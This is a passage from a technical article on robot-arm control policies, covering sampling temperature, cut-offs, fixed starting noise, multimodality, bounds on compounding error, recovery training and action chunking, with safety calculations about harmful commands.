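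On LIBERO's ten long tasks, using the median succeeded in 98.6% of 1,000 episodes. Sampling between levels 0.1 and 0.9 lowered this to 93.0%, or 70 failures instead of 14. Sampling between 0.4 and 0.6 gave 99.6%, or four failures. That was the best of more than a dozen sampled settings, so some of its ten-episode lead over the median may be luck.

Wang and colleagues then built a scene in which the median command was bound to perform poorly. A box stood between the gripper and a can of soup, and the training data consisted of two demonstrations that started from identical images, one passing the box on the left and the other on the right. The median command lay between the two detours, and every run that used it failed. Two ordinary regression policies, which output a single value for each command, also scored 0%. Sampling from the quantiles succeeded in 6% of 100 episodes, and a variant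 that favoured the quantile levels where the model had concentrated its probability reached 13%.

Without the box, the median and both regression policies succeeded every time, because a path between the two demonstrated routes also led to the can. The same two sampling rules scored 92% and 95% in this setup.

This scene shows that a random draw can help a policy succeed when its default command is bad, though not reliably. Changing the width of the window gave success rates of 3% to 15%, with no steady trend. A flow policy trained on the same two demonstrations scored 0% with the box and 3% without it, so random output did not guarantee a usable detour. All episodes began from one fixed state, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how often it matters.

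### Filling in a chunk by confidence

A token-based policy can predict many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. In *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), all 56 tokens of an eight-step chunk start out blank. In each of 12 rounds, the network predicts every blank token, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks the rest again. It can also blank a token it filled in an earlier round if the confidence for that token has dropped. Generating a chunk took 69 ms, compared with 136 ms for OpenVLA's left-to-right decoding.

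Random draws could be useful early in this process, when later rounds can still correct them. The researchers therefore lowered the temperature steadily from 1 to 0. This schedule succeeded in 96.8% of episodes on ten LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.2% at a constant temperature of 0 and 96.4% at a constant temperature of 1. If each schedule was tested on the paper's usual 500 episodes, the best and worst differ by only three episodes, too few to favour any of them.

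### Fixing the starting noise

Pan and colleagues found that fixing a flow policy's starting noise at zero made almost no difference in their tests. But Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) found in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that fixing it at other values can make a very large difference.

One method draws a set of random noise vectors, runs the unchanged policy several times with each, and keeps the vector with the best results. The robot then starts every chunk from that vector. With enough searching, the chosen vector beat fresh random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. On a real arm picking up a block, testing six vectors with 25 trials each raised success from 80% to 98% in 50 new trials. Success in assembling a piston rose from 60% to 88% in 25 new trials.

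The same search on the block task found a vector with which the arm succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. In a simulated picking task, 400 vectors produced success rates from about 5% to nearly 100%. The share of vectors that beat fresh noise also depends on the task. It was only 2.5% of 200 vectors in one case and more than half in another.

These results are compatible with the finding that zero noise is harmless, because zero is the centre of the noise distribution and a random vector usually lies far from it. For the example arm's 56 numbers, the typical distance is $\sqrt{56}\approx 7.5$. A constant vector can also push every chunk in the same direction. Suppose each draw shifts the end of a chunk by 2 mm to the left or right. Over ten chunks, fresh draws partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 6 mm. A constant vector that always shifts the arm left leaves an error of 20 mm,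 unless the policy corrects the drift from new images.

An engineer can accidentally hold the noise constant by resetting the random seed before every chunk, perhaps to make runs reproducible. The robot then receives the same arbitrary noise vector each time. Patil and colleagues show that such a vector can be much worse than ordinary random noise, so it needs its own test. Seeding the generator once at the start of a run makes the draws repeatable while still varying them between chunks.

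### Do robots need several valid motions?

The usual argument for random policies is that some tasks have several good solutions. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Researchers call each group of similar valid motions a mode.

Pan and colleagues argue that the ability to represent several modes doesn't explain why flow policies succeed. They replaced human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that ran without noise, which removed any random choice between modes. Flow policies still beat regression (72% to 64%). The gap was larger with the human data (78% to 58%), so variety in the demonstrations may explain part of the advantage.

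They then built a policy that makes a first guess at the chunk and refines it in a second pass. Training adds noise to the second pass's input, but the finished policy uses none. It succeeded in 82.2% of episodes on LIBERO's ten long tasks, compared with 81.6% for a flow policy and 78.0% for regression. Noise during training therefore seems to help the network learn, even if the robot draws no random numbers when it runs.

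Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, looked for modes in the benchmarks by grouping recorded motions that followed similar observations and estimating the number of distinct groups. For 30-step motions, the average was 1.03 in LIBERO, 1.01 in the block-pushing task Push-T and 1.23 in a simulated kitchen. These datasets rarely contain more than one distinct motion for similar observations, so they can't be used to test how well a policy chooses between several. The researchers left open whether the same is true of large real-robot datasets.

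The researchers also recorded a real task with two clearly different ways to grasp a piece of tissue, and the estimate for it was 2.27. Regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed onto one of them during training succeeded 85% of the time. The robot had to commit to a valid motion, but it didn't need to be able to produce both.

Greedy decoding meets that requirement more easily than regression does. If the network assigns a 45% probability to turning left, 40% to turning right and 1% to the middle, regression may steer into the middle, but greedy decoding turns left. Each later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the chunk can follow the same route. The risk of averaging two routes is therefore no reason to raise the temperature of a token-based policy.

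Random starting noise has its own weakness when there are several modes. A flow policy maps noise to motion continuously, so some noise vectors between those that lead left and those that lead right will lead into the middle. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth map can't give substantial probability to many widely separated modes. To cover them, the map must either change very sharply or pass through invalid motions. In their two hardest navigation tests, each with 16 valid routes, a flow policy found at least 15 of the routes but reached the goal in only 47% and 41% of runs.

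### What success rates hide

None of these experiments measured how often the robot drew a token that could hurt someone. A simple calculation shows how strongly that rate depends on the temperature. Suppose that, at every draw, one harmful token has a score 11.5 below the top token's score, and that the top token holds nearly all the probability. The chance of drawing the harmful token is then

$$p_{\text{harm}}\approx e^{-11.5/\tau}$$

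The example arm draws 252,000 tokens per hour of motion.

| Temperature | Chance per draw | Harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 9.7 billion | one in 4.4 years of continuous motion |
| 1 | 1 in 99,000 | about 2.5 per hour |
| 1.5 | 1 in 2,100 | about 118 per hour |

A benchmark could easily miss the difference between the first two rows. The arm draws 2,100 tokens in a 30-second episode. At temperature 1, about 2% of episodes would contain a harmful token, or roughly ten in a test of 500. If the arm still finished the task in half of those, the success rate would fall by one percentage point, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of about two points for a 76% success rate over 500 episodes. The benchmark would also count an episode as a success if the arm struck someone's hand on the way to the tray but still delivered the cup.

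The assumption most likely to fail is that the score gap stays constant. The gap changes with the scene, and most harmful tokens come from the moments when it is small. If it shrank to 4 in just 1% of draws, those draws alone would produce about 45 harmful tokens an hour at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, they would produce one about every 70 minutes instead of one in several years. A low temperature is therefore a weak safeguard when the gap is small.

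The calculation also assumes a single harmful token. Ten tokens with the same gap would raise the rate tenfold. If one wrong token makes the next more likely to be wrong, errors would cluster, which the average rate doesn't show. An engineer can replace these assumptions with measurements by logging the scores on recorded images and adding up the probability of every token that would break a chosen limit, for example by commanding a reversal at high speed. This works even for events too rare to appear in a test run.

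### Cutting off the tail

A cut-off sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. Under the table's assumptions, top-p with $p=0.95$ would keep only the top token at all three temperatures, so the harmful token could never occur. Top-k with $k=40$ would also remove it if at least 40 tokens score higher.

Another rule, min-p, ties the limit to the top token. It keeps only tokens with at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's probability, which means that their scores lie within

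$$\tau\ln\frac{1}{m}$$

of the top score. With $m=0.05$, this distance is 3.0 at temperature 1 and 4.5 at temperature 1.5, so a token 11.5 below the top is far outside it. The rule adapts to the network's confidence: it keeps few tokens when one stands out and many when several are close.

Cut-offs did little or no harm to performance in the tests by Choi's group. OpenVLA scored 76.5% to 77.2% with them and 76.2% to 76.7% without. For a controller that samples, a cut-off is therefore an easy choice. But it removes tokens for being improbable, and a harmful token can be probable. In the three-bin example, top-k with $k=40$ keeps the backward jerk even at temperature 1, because there are only three bins. Min-p with $m=0.05$ and top-p with $p=0.95$ both remove it at temperature 1 but keep it at temperature 2.

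If sampling is worth trying on the example arm, a temperature of at most 1 with top-p or min-p is the safer starting point. Drawing several candidate chunks and picking one also needs some randomness, and the same cut-offs can be used for each candidate.

### When greedy decoding fails

Greedy decoding eliminates the tail, but it makes errors in the top choice systematic. In Wang's obstacle scene, repeated runs of the median policy produced identical actions and paths in the simulator, so a hundred failures there gave no more information than one. Choi and colleagues show a similar risk in a single illustrated case on a real arm, which took a direct path and hit a bowl under greedy decoding but took a higher path over it with SCALE.

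A greedy controller can also get stuck even when all its commands decode properly. Robot operators often pause before a delicate step, and every pause is recorded as the same bin, zero displacement. The movements that follow vary, so their probability is spread over many bins. Suppose standing still has a probability of 10%, while 20 different forward movements have 4.5% each. The total probability of moving is 90%, but greedy decoding selects standing still because it is the most likely single command. The next image looks the same, so the arm may stay there indefinitely. At temperature 1, it would probably move at the next command.

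With greedy decoding, identical robots given the same input all succeed or all fail. Suppose 100 identical arms encounter a new type of cup, and success depends on one token. If the network gives the right token a probability of 60%, all 100 greedy arms succeed, while about 40 of the arms sampling at temperature 1 fail. If the right token has a probability of only 40% and a wrong one has a higher probability, all the greedy arms fail, while about 40 of the sampling arms succeed. The sampling arms can also try again, and about 78% will have succeeded after three attempts if the attempts are independent. On real robots, small differences in lighting, camera noise and object position make this contrast less sharp.

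An error that recurs under the same conditions is easier for engineers to reproduce, diagnose and block than one that appears once in 99,000 draws. But if testing misses a recurring error, every robot with that model will have the same fault. Sampling might give a robot a better chance of avoiding the fault on a second attempt, but that helps little when a wrong first attempt can injure someone.

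### The same input can still produce different commands

Even without random draws, a network doesn't always return the same scores for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually keep long sums in a more precise format, which makes these differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

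The order of addition can change when a server processes several requests together in a batch. For efficiency, the software may split the same sum differently depending on the batch size. If a robot uses a hosted model, the batch size can depend on how many other customers are sending images at the same moment. A different graphics processor or software version can also change the order.

Most of these differences are too small to change the top token. Greedy decoding is least reproducible when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, because a change in the last digits can then reverse their order. Switching between bins 192 and 193 moves the gripper by 0.39 mm, but switching between a left turn and a right turn changes the route, and the model bases all later tokens on the new choice.

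Results can be reproduced under controlled conditions. Wang's group processed eight simulated environments at a time and compared the first two chunks with results computed one at a time. An operator can make results more reproducible by running one request at a time on the robot's own computer, fixing the software versions and using routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size.

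After an incident, a random seed and a temperature may not be enough to reconstruct what happened. A log should also contain the camera images, the tokens or starting noise, the scores of the most likely tokens, and the commands the software sent to the arm. With those records, an investigator can tell whether the controller drew an unlikely token or the most likely one.

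## How small errors grow during an episode

A wrong token can do damage beyond its own movement in two ways. Within a chunk, it makes other wrong tokens more likely. Over an episode, a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, so the policy may have to act in a situation missing from its training data. Through this second process, which researchers call compounding error, small command errors can leave the robot much further from the demonstrated motion than the size of any one error suggests.

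Errors occur even with greedy decoding, and random sampling adds more. Whether they grow or fade during an episode depends mainly on how the robot and the policy respond to them.

### Within one chunk

During training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens. At run time it receives its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a calculation by Kääriäinen that shows how much this can matter. Suppose each token has only two possible values, and the network works out each one from the token before it, with an error probability of $e$. After one slip, all later tokens are wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. Over $n$ tokens, the expected number of wrong ones is

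$$\frac{n}{2}+\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{n+1}}{4e}$$

For the example arm's 56 tokens and $e=0.001$, this gives an average of 1.5 wrong tokens per chunk. If each slip affected only its own token, the average would be 0.056.

A VLA model should do better than this, because it also has the image and the instruction at every position and can return to a sensible motion after an error. The error also stops spreading at the end of the chunk, because the network starts the next chunk from a new image. But by then the arm is in the wrong place, and errors begin to compound over time.

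### Does success fall as (1 − e)^n?

A popular argument holds that token-by-token generation must fail on long tasks. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, and a single wrong token ruins the result, then a run of $n$ tokens succeeds with probability $(1-e)^n$. The example arm uses 2,100 tokens in a 30-second episode. With $e=0.001$, it would succeed in 12% of 30-second episodes and 0.02% of two-minute episodes.

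Measured success rates don't fit this if $e$ is the ordinary token error rate. In tests by Chen and colleagues, nearly all greedy predictions differed from the expert's tokens, yet the better policies still completed most of their episodes. So $e$ has to be the rate of errors the robot can't recover from.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.001, but all the errors occur in the 10% of episodes that have an unfamiliar cup. The arm then succeeds in about 90% of episodes instead of 12%.

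Correcting errors changes the result even more. If each command has a 0.1% chance of putting the arm off course, and an off-course arm has a 20% chance of recovering at each command, the arm spends about 0.5% of its time off course, however long the episode lasts. The exponential decline applies only when an error ends the task, for example because the cup has fallen to the floor.

### Counting mistakes

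In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that makes the same pessimistic assumption about recovery but doesn't need independence. An episode has $H$ commands, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the average probability that the policy's command differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through exactly those states, so the chance of any mistake is at most $He$. After a mistake, it pays at most 1 for each remaining step. The expected total cost $J$ therefore satisfies

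$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{expert})+H^2e$$

For a 30-second episode with 300 commands and $e=0.001$, the extra cost can be up to 90 steps. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning the cost does grow this fast in some tasks.

They also show how much recovery helps. If the expert could take over after any single mistake and finish at an extra cost of at most $u$, the bound becomes $uHe$. With $u=5$, the bound falls from 90 steps to 1.5. However, $e$ is now measured on the states that the policy itself visits, where behavior cloning doesn't control the error. The value of $u$ also depends on the task. It is small if the arm is a few millimetres off, but can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode if the arm drops the cup.

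The quadratic bound takes only the rate of mistakes into account. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain a better guarantee for the log loss, the usual training loss of token-based robot models. They assume that the expert always gives the same command in the same state and that the set $\Pi$ of policies available to training includes the expert's. With $m$ demonstrations, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

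$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward for an episode. If only the final result counts, $R=1$ and the length of the episode drops out. If each step earns a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and the shortfall grows linearly. Both statements assume that one network handles all time steps, as VLA models do.

The improvement comes from analyzing whole episodes. Log loss adds up over all the commands in a demonstration, so minimizing it fits the probability of the entire demonstration. Foster's group uses this to bound the chance that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. That chance is the same whichever of them controls the robot, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. The bound therefore has no extra penalty for moving from the expert's states to the policy's. In experiments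 with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

The guarantee applies to a policy that samples commands from its learned probabilities. Greedy decoding at most doubles the bound, because it can differ from the expert only where the expert's token has a learned probability of at most one half. In those cases, sampling would differ from the expert at least half the time.

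Human operators, however, don't always give the same command in the same state. When the expert varies in this way, the worst-case shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed also grows with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general.

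### When every command is slightly off

These theorems treat a command as either right or wrong, which doesn't suit continuous motion. A displacement that differs from the expert's by 0.1 mm counts as wrong, though it may be just as good. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets ever closer to a smooth function as it receives more samples, yet its expected rate of failing to match the function exactly stays at 100%. For a robot, it is more useful to ask how far a small error eventually moves it.

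A one-dimensional model is enough to see the main effect. Let $x_t$ be the gripper's offset from its intended path, and let each command add a new error $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t$$

The number $a$ is the share of the old offset that remains after the robot and the policy have reacted to it. Assume for now that the arm takes a new image after every command, and that the only new error is the rounding error from the 256 bins, at most 0.195 mm. After 50 steps, or 5 seconds, the offset is:

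| $a$ | Error of 0.195 mm in the same direction every time | Independent errors between −0.195 and +0.195 mm (typical offset) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 1 | 9.8 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 1.1 | 227 mm | 29 mm |

With $a=0.9$, the offset levels off at $0.195/(1-0.9)=1.95$ mm. With $a=1.1$, the same rounding error produces an offset of 23 cm.

The value of $a$ depends partly on the policy. With displacement commands, an arm that never corrects itself has $a=1$, because an old offset stays the same. A policy that removes a tenth of the offset at each step lowers $a$ to 0.9, while one that increases the offset by a tenth raises it to 1.1. Overcorrection can increase the offset just as much. If the gripper is 10 mm too far left and the policy moves it 21 mm to the right, it ends up 11 mm too far right.

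### Exponential growth in a stable system

Control engineers call a system incrementally stable if two runs with slightly different starts or commands stay close together. The exponential version, which Simchowitz's group uses, requires that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

for some $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$. Here $x$ and $x'$ are the states in the two runs, and $u$ and $u'$ are the commands. The effect of any difference shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at each step.

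In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot arm behaves this way when the policy outputs target positions, because the low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards the target. The example arm does not quite meet this condition because its commands are displacements, so a wrong command leaves an offset that does not fade by itself.

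One might expect a stable robot to forgive small errors, but Simchowitz's group proves that it may not. In their construction, the robot is stable without any commands and also under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner doesn't know how the robot responds to commands. It must also produce a "simple" policy, which reacts only to the current state, changes its average command smoothly as the state changes, and adds the same kind of random noise everywhere. With $m$ demonstrations, the learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about $\epsilon_m$. Yet for any training method, there is a task in the family on which the expected error at run time is at least

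$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^H\epsilon_m,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the average command can change. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps and 2 million after 300, although the second term caps the error.

The proof uses two robots that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each can move in two directions, which I will call forward and sideways.

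The expert never has a sideways offset, so the demonstrations don't show how it would correct one. Let $k$ be the policy's sideways command per millimetre of sideways offset. With the constants from the group's simulation, the first robot is stable only if $k$ lies between −2.125 and −0.125, and the second only if it lies between −0.031 and 1.969. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, $k\approx-0.08$, lets the offset grow by 4.7% per step on either robot.

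Sending no sideways correction doesn't solve the problem, even though both robots are stable when they receive no commands at all. In the first robot, a coupling between the two directions damps sideways offsets. The expert's response to forward motion cancels this coupling, so a policy that copies the response removes the damping.

The theorem leaves several ways to avoid its conclusion, and a simpler case shows how they work. Suppose the offset grows by 10% per step and may change sign each time, but the policy doesn't know whether it does. Then one of the commands $+1.1x$ and $-1.1x$ would cancel the offset, and the other would make it 2.2 times as large.

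- A policy with a clock can alternate between the two commands, which removes the offset within two steps. A policy with a memory can compare earlier states and work out which command is right.
- A policy that reacts abruptly can use one command in some narrow bands of distance and the other command in the bands between them. The offset then grows by a factor of at most 4.84 before it disappears.
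- A random policy can toss a coin between the two commands at every step. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has an offset.

The coin toss works because the size of the random command depends on the state. But in the one unlucky run, an initial offset of 0.195 mm grew to 52 cm. Such a policy could have a very high success rate and still be dangerous to people nearby.

If the robot is unstable without the expert's control, none of these approaches works in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in tasks with enough dimensions, the error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever policy the learner produces from ordinary demonstrations.

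The researchers also simulated a four-dimensional version of the stable construction. Each policy learned from 8,192 demonstrations and then ran for up to 32 steps, from 16 starting states for each of five training seeds. They measured the largest offset in a direction where the expert stays at zero. For an ordinary regression policy, this offset grew sharply during an episode. It also got worse as training continued, even though the error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a low validation loss did not indicate a small offset.

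A diffusion policy did better, and better still when its commands were executed in chunks of four or eight. With chunking, errors did not grow exponentially, which the researchers attribute to the robot's stability while it carries out a chunk without feedback. Random commands caused larger offsets at first but eventually did better than the learned policies, because they did not feed old errors back into the robot. The researchers designed this system to be difficult, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but does not estimate how often it affects real arms.

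### Why tokens can keep growth polynomial

Rounding commands to tokens makes exact matches possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, use this to prove that errors grow only polynomially under two conditions. The robot must be incrementally stable, and the policy must be smooth in terms of probabilities: when the state shifts slightly, the chance of picking a different command may rise only in proportion to the shift. For an expert who varies, the shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

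$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}}+H^2\epsilon_q$$

where $\epsilon_q$ is the average rounding error of the tokenizer. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second.

A greedy policy normally fails the smoothness condition because a tiny shift can change its top token, making the chance of a different command jump from 0 to 1. Cao and Xie therefore also prove a version of their result that ignores command changes below a chosen threshold. Bins suit this version because crossing a bin boundary changes the example arm's command by only 0.39 mm. If the expert's command changes by 0.5 mm for every millimetre of offset and the threshold is 1 mm, the binned command changes by no more than the threshold for offsets up to $(1-0.39)/0.5=1.2$ mm.

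A learned codebook provides no such guarantee. It can map two nearly equal commands to entries that decode to very different motions, and its average error will still be low if one of those commands is rare in the demonstrations. Cao and Xie construct a case with a stable robot, a smooth expert and unlimited data in which the tokenizer's average error on the expert's motion can be made arbitrarily small. The policy that copies the expert through this tokenizer still loses a fixed amount of reward per step on average, because its first small errors lead it to states where the tokenizer is inaccurate.

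The small policies that Zhan and colleagues tested did far better with a learned codebook than with bins, so this worst case doesn't make bins the better choice overall. Cao and Xie's bounds assume that training finds a good policy, which long sequences of bin tokens can prevent. Their result is still a reason to test a learned tokenizer on motions that deviate slightly from the demonstrations.

### How the two results fit together

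Simchowitz's group and Cao and Xie both assume a stable robot and a smooth policy, but they define "smooth" differently. In the Simchowitz group's exponential lower bound, the average command changes gradually with the state. An offset of 0.1 mm therefore produces a slightly different command, possibly in the wrong direction, and the error feeds back at every step. Under Cao and Xie's condition, when the robot is 0.1 mm off the expert's path, the policy will probably give exactly the command it would have given on the path, and the robot's own stability then removes the offset.

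Rounding to bins doesn't guarantee this behaviour. Suppose command errors of up to 1 mm can shift the robot by at most $g$ mm. To rule out the quadratic term for a deterministic expert, Cao and Xie need the expert's command to change by less than $1/g$ mm per millimetre of shift. In the simulated version of Simchowitz's construction, $g$ is at least 16, so the limit is at most 1/16 mm per millimetre, but the expert's command changes by about 1 mm per millimetre. The construction is therefore far outside the range where the polynomial guarantee is useful. Simchowitz's group also warns that rounding errors can grow exponentially.

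For a real controller, the number of tokens matters less than how strongly the policy reacts to small changes in the image and how quickly the robot recovers from a wrong command. An engineer can test both by nudging the arm a few millimetres off its path and recording whether the offset shrinks.

### What random sampling adds

In the one-dimensional model, sampling mainly increases the new error $w_t$. In the earlier three-bin example, suppose that bin 192 is correct at every step, bin 193 moves the gripper 0.39 mm too far, and bin 64 leaves it 50 mm short. With $a=0.9$ and the same scores at every step, the long-run typical offset is 14 mm at temperature 1 and 2 mm at temperature 0.5. Keeping only the top two tokens reduces it to 1.1 mm even at temperature 1, because this removes bin 64, the rare backward jerk that causes nearly all the added error.

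The value of $a$ determines how long the effect of a jerk lasts. After one second, a single 50 mm error has shrunk to 17 mm if $a=0.9$, is still 50 mm if $a=1$, and has grown to 130 mm if $a=1.1$.

Unlike the systematic errors of greedy decoding, random errors partly cancel. Suppose the ideal displacement lies exactly between bins 192 and 193. Greedy decoding rounds it the same way every time, and with $a=0.9$ the offset builds up to 1.95 mm. Sampling the two bins with equal probability gives a typical offset of 0.45 mm. This reduction is tiny compared with the effect of one jerk, so it justifies sampling only among nearly identical motions.

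Sampling also makes the policy smoother in Cao and Xie's sense. When two tokens compete, the probability of choosing the first changes by at most $1/(4\tau)$ per unit change in the difference between their scores, where $\tau$ is the temperature, whereas greedy decoding switches abruptly. However, their bound for varying experts, like that of Foster's group, applies to the probabilities the network learned, which means sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off. Changing the temperature produces a different policy. The bounds also concern average reward, so they don't show that sampling from the full distribution is safe.

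Raising the temperature does not avoid the exponential lower bound as the coin toss does. The coin toss selects between two corrections whose size matches the offset. A softmax policy could represent this choice, but demonstrations without sideways offsets provide no training signal for learning it. A higher temperature only spreads probability over tokens the network already scores highly, and the lower bound still holds when the same noise is added in every state.

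### Teaching the policy to recover

The most direct remedy is to show the policy what to do after an error. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) for this purpose. The policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the command they would have given in each state it reaches, and the policy then trains on the old and new data together. Repeating this brings the training data closer to the states the policy visits. After enough rounds, the best policy's extra cost is at most about $uHe$, where $e$ is now the error rate that training can achieve on the collected states.

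Collecting expert corrections on a real arm means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes while a person corrects it. The theoretical benefit is also smaller than it once seemed. Foster et al. prove that if one network handles all time steps, there are some tasks in which expert corrections don't improve on log-loss training, even when the expert recovers easily. The result assumes the network can represent the expert exactly. When it can't, or when commands are continuous, corrections may still help a great deal.

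More varied demonstrations avoid the repeated rounds. Zhang's group adds random noise to the expert's commands during data collection. The robot executes the noisy command, but the dataset records the command that the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next commands show how to return. If $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and half of the demonstrations are free of it, the squared error over an episode of $H$ steps is at most of the order of

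$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{squared error on the mixed demonstrations}$$

This holds even if the robot is unstable by itself, as long as it is stable under the expert's control, the dynamics and policies are smooth, and the noise isn't too large. It is consistent with the lower bound for unstable robots, because that bound applies only to learning from undisturbed demonstrations.

Simple noise is enough because it disturbs the robot most in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the policy gets the most practice correcting those errors. The policy's own errors grow slowly in the directions that the noise barely affects.

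Zhang and colleagues tested noise of about 0.4, on a command scale from −1 to 1, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Performance improved when they recorded the intended commands but collapsed when they recorded the noisy ones. Noisy demonstrations collected in a single round worked about as well as DAgger. The demonstrations without noise also help because using only noisy ones shifts the average path and gives the policy fewer examples of the path it should follow.

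Simchowitz's group reaches a related conclusion without prescribing how to collect the data. Plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrated states are spread widely enough around the expert's path and the robot is stable under a smooth expert's control. A large dataset of nearly identical, flawless runs doesn't meet the first condition.

On the example arm, noise of 0.4 would be 20 mm per command along each axis. That may be acceptable while the gripper crosses an empty table, but not while it lowers a full cup onto a tray. Zhang's group cautions that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous tasks. An operator could use less noise near contact or start some demonstrations from slightly wrong positions, so that the data still include recoveries.

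## Choosing how long to act before looking again

A controller that predicts eight commands can execute the first two, discard the rest and predict a new chunk from a new image. The operator can usually set the number it executes, called the execution horizon, without retraining. A short horizon lets the robot correct its mistakes sooner, but it also gives the policy more chances to react wrongly to an old error and adds more random draws, each of which can contradict the previous one.

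### Why executing a whole chunk can help

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proved that executing chunks can stop errors from growing exponentially, under three conditions:

- The robot is incrementally stable without any help from the policy, so the effect of a wrong command shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per step.
- The policy's commands change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the robot's state.
- Each chunk is what the policy would do in some model of the robot in which offsets die away. The model doesn't have to be accurate.

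If $C$ is the constant from the definition of stability, the number of executed commands must exceed

$$\frac{\log\big(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } C\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

The squared error over an episode is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode lasts. The exponential lower bound on imitation doesn't apply, because it covers only policies that react to the current state at every step.

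Suppose an offset would shrink to 80% of its size at each step on its own, but the policy adds a wrong correction worth 30% of the offset. If the policy makes a new prediction at every step, the offset grows by 10% each time and more than doubles in eight steps. If the policy instead plans eight steps at once and only the first contains the wrong correction, the offset grows to 110% of its original size and then shrinks to 23% by the eighth step. The third condition rules out chunks that repeat the same wrong correction in all eight commands, which would leave the offset at 142%.

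Zhang's group tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The demonstrations came from a policy that used neither randomness nor memory, so neither could explain a benefit from chunking. The success rate rose sharply when the robot executed a few commands at a time instead of one, and fell again when chunks became very long. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first command did not give the same benefit.

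Executing chunks failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no low-level controller to pull it back towards a target position. The example arm lies between these cases. Its offsets don't fade by themselves, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Is stability the real reason?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) checks the first condition in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error of typical size to one command, replayed the remaining commands unchanged and tracked the gap between this run and an undisturbed one. Over 24 steps, the gap clearly shrank for at most 5.5% of starting states and clearly grew for 3% to 31%, depending on the task and on how the states were collected. Most states showed no clear trend.

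Over the first eight steps, the gap clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, and then it tended to level off. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the gap shrink. These robots rarely absorbed an error as the theorem assumes, but the errors didn't keep growing exponentially either.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation. Human operators remember what they have just done, but many policies receive only the last one or two images. A policy that copies an operator's pause therefore has no record of how long it has already waited. Executing a longer chunk of actions carries it through the pause.

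To test this, the researchers trained policies to attach a table leg in simulation. Executing six commands at a time worked best with human demonstrations, while executing one worked best with a scripted demonstrator that had no memory. Adding human-like pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script restored the advantage of longer execution. Giving the policy more history also helped. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four commands reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy given two images.

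This seems to conflict with the Tool Hang result, where longer execution helped even though the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng's group suggests that Zhang's small datasets made compounding errors unusually important. The group's data support this, since with only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless script did best when executing four commands at a time. Chunking therefore seems to protect against compounding errors mainly when data are scarce, and to make up for missing memory otherwise.

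### How far the arm moves on old information

The robot gets no feedback during the 0.8 seconds it takes to execute all eight commands. In that time, the example arm can travel 40 cm along one axis, or 69 cm diagonally at full speed along all three, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.2 m.

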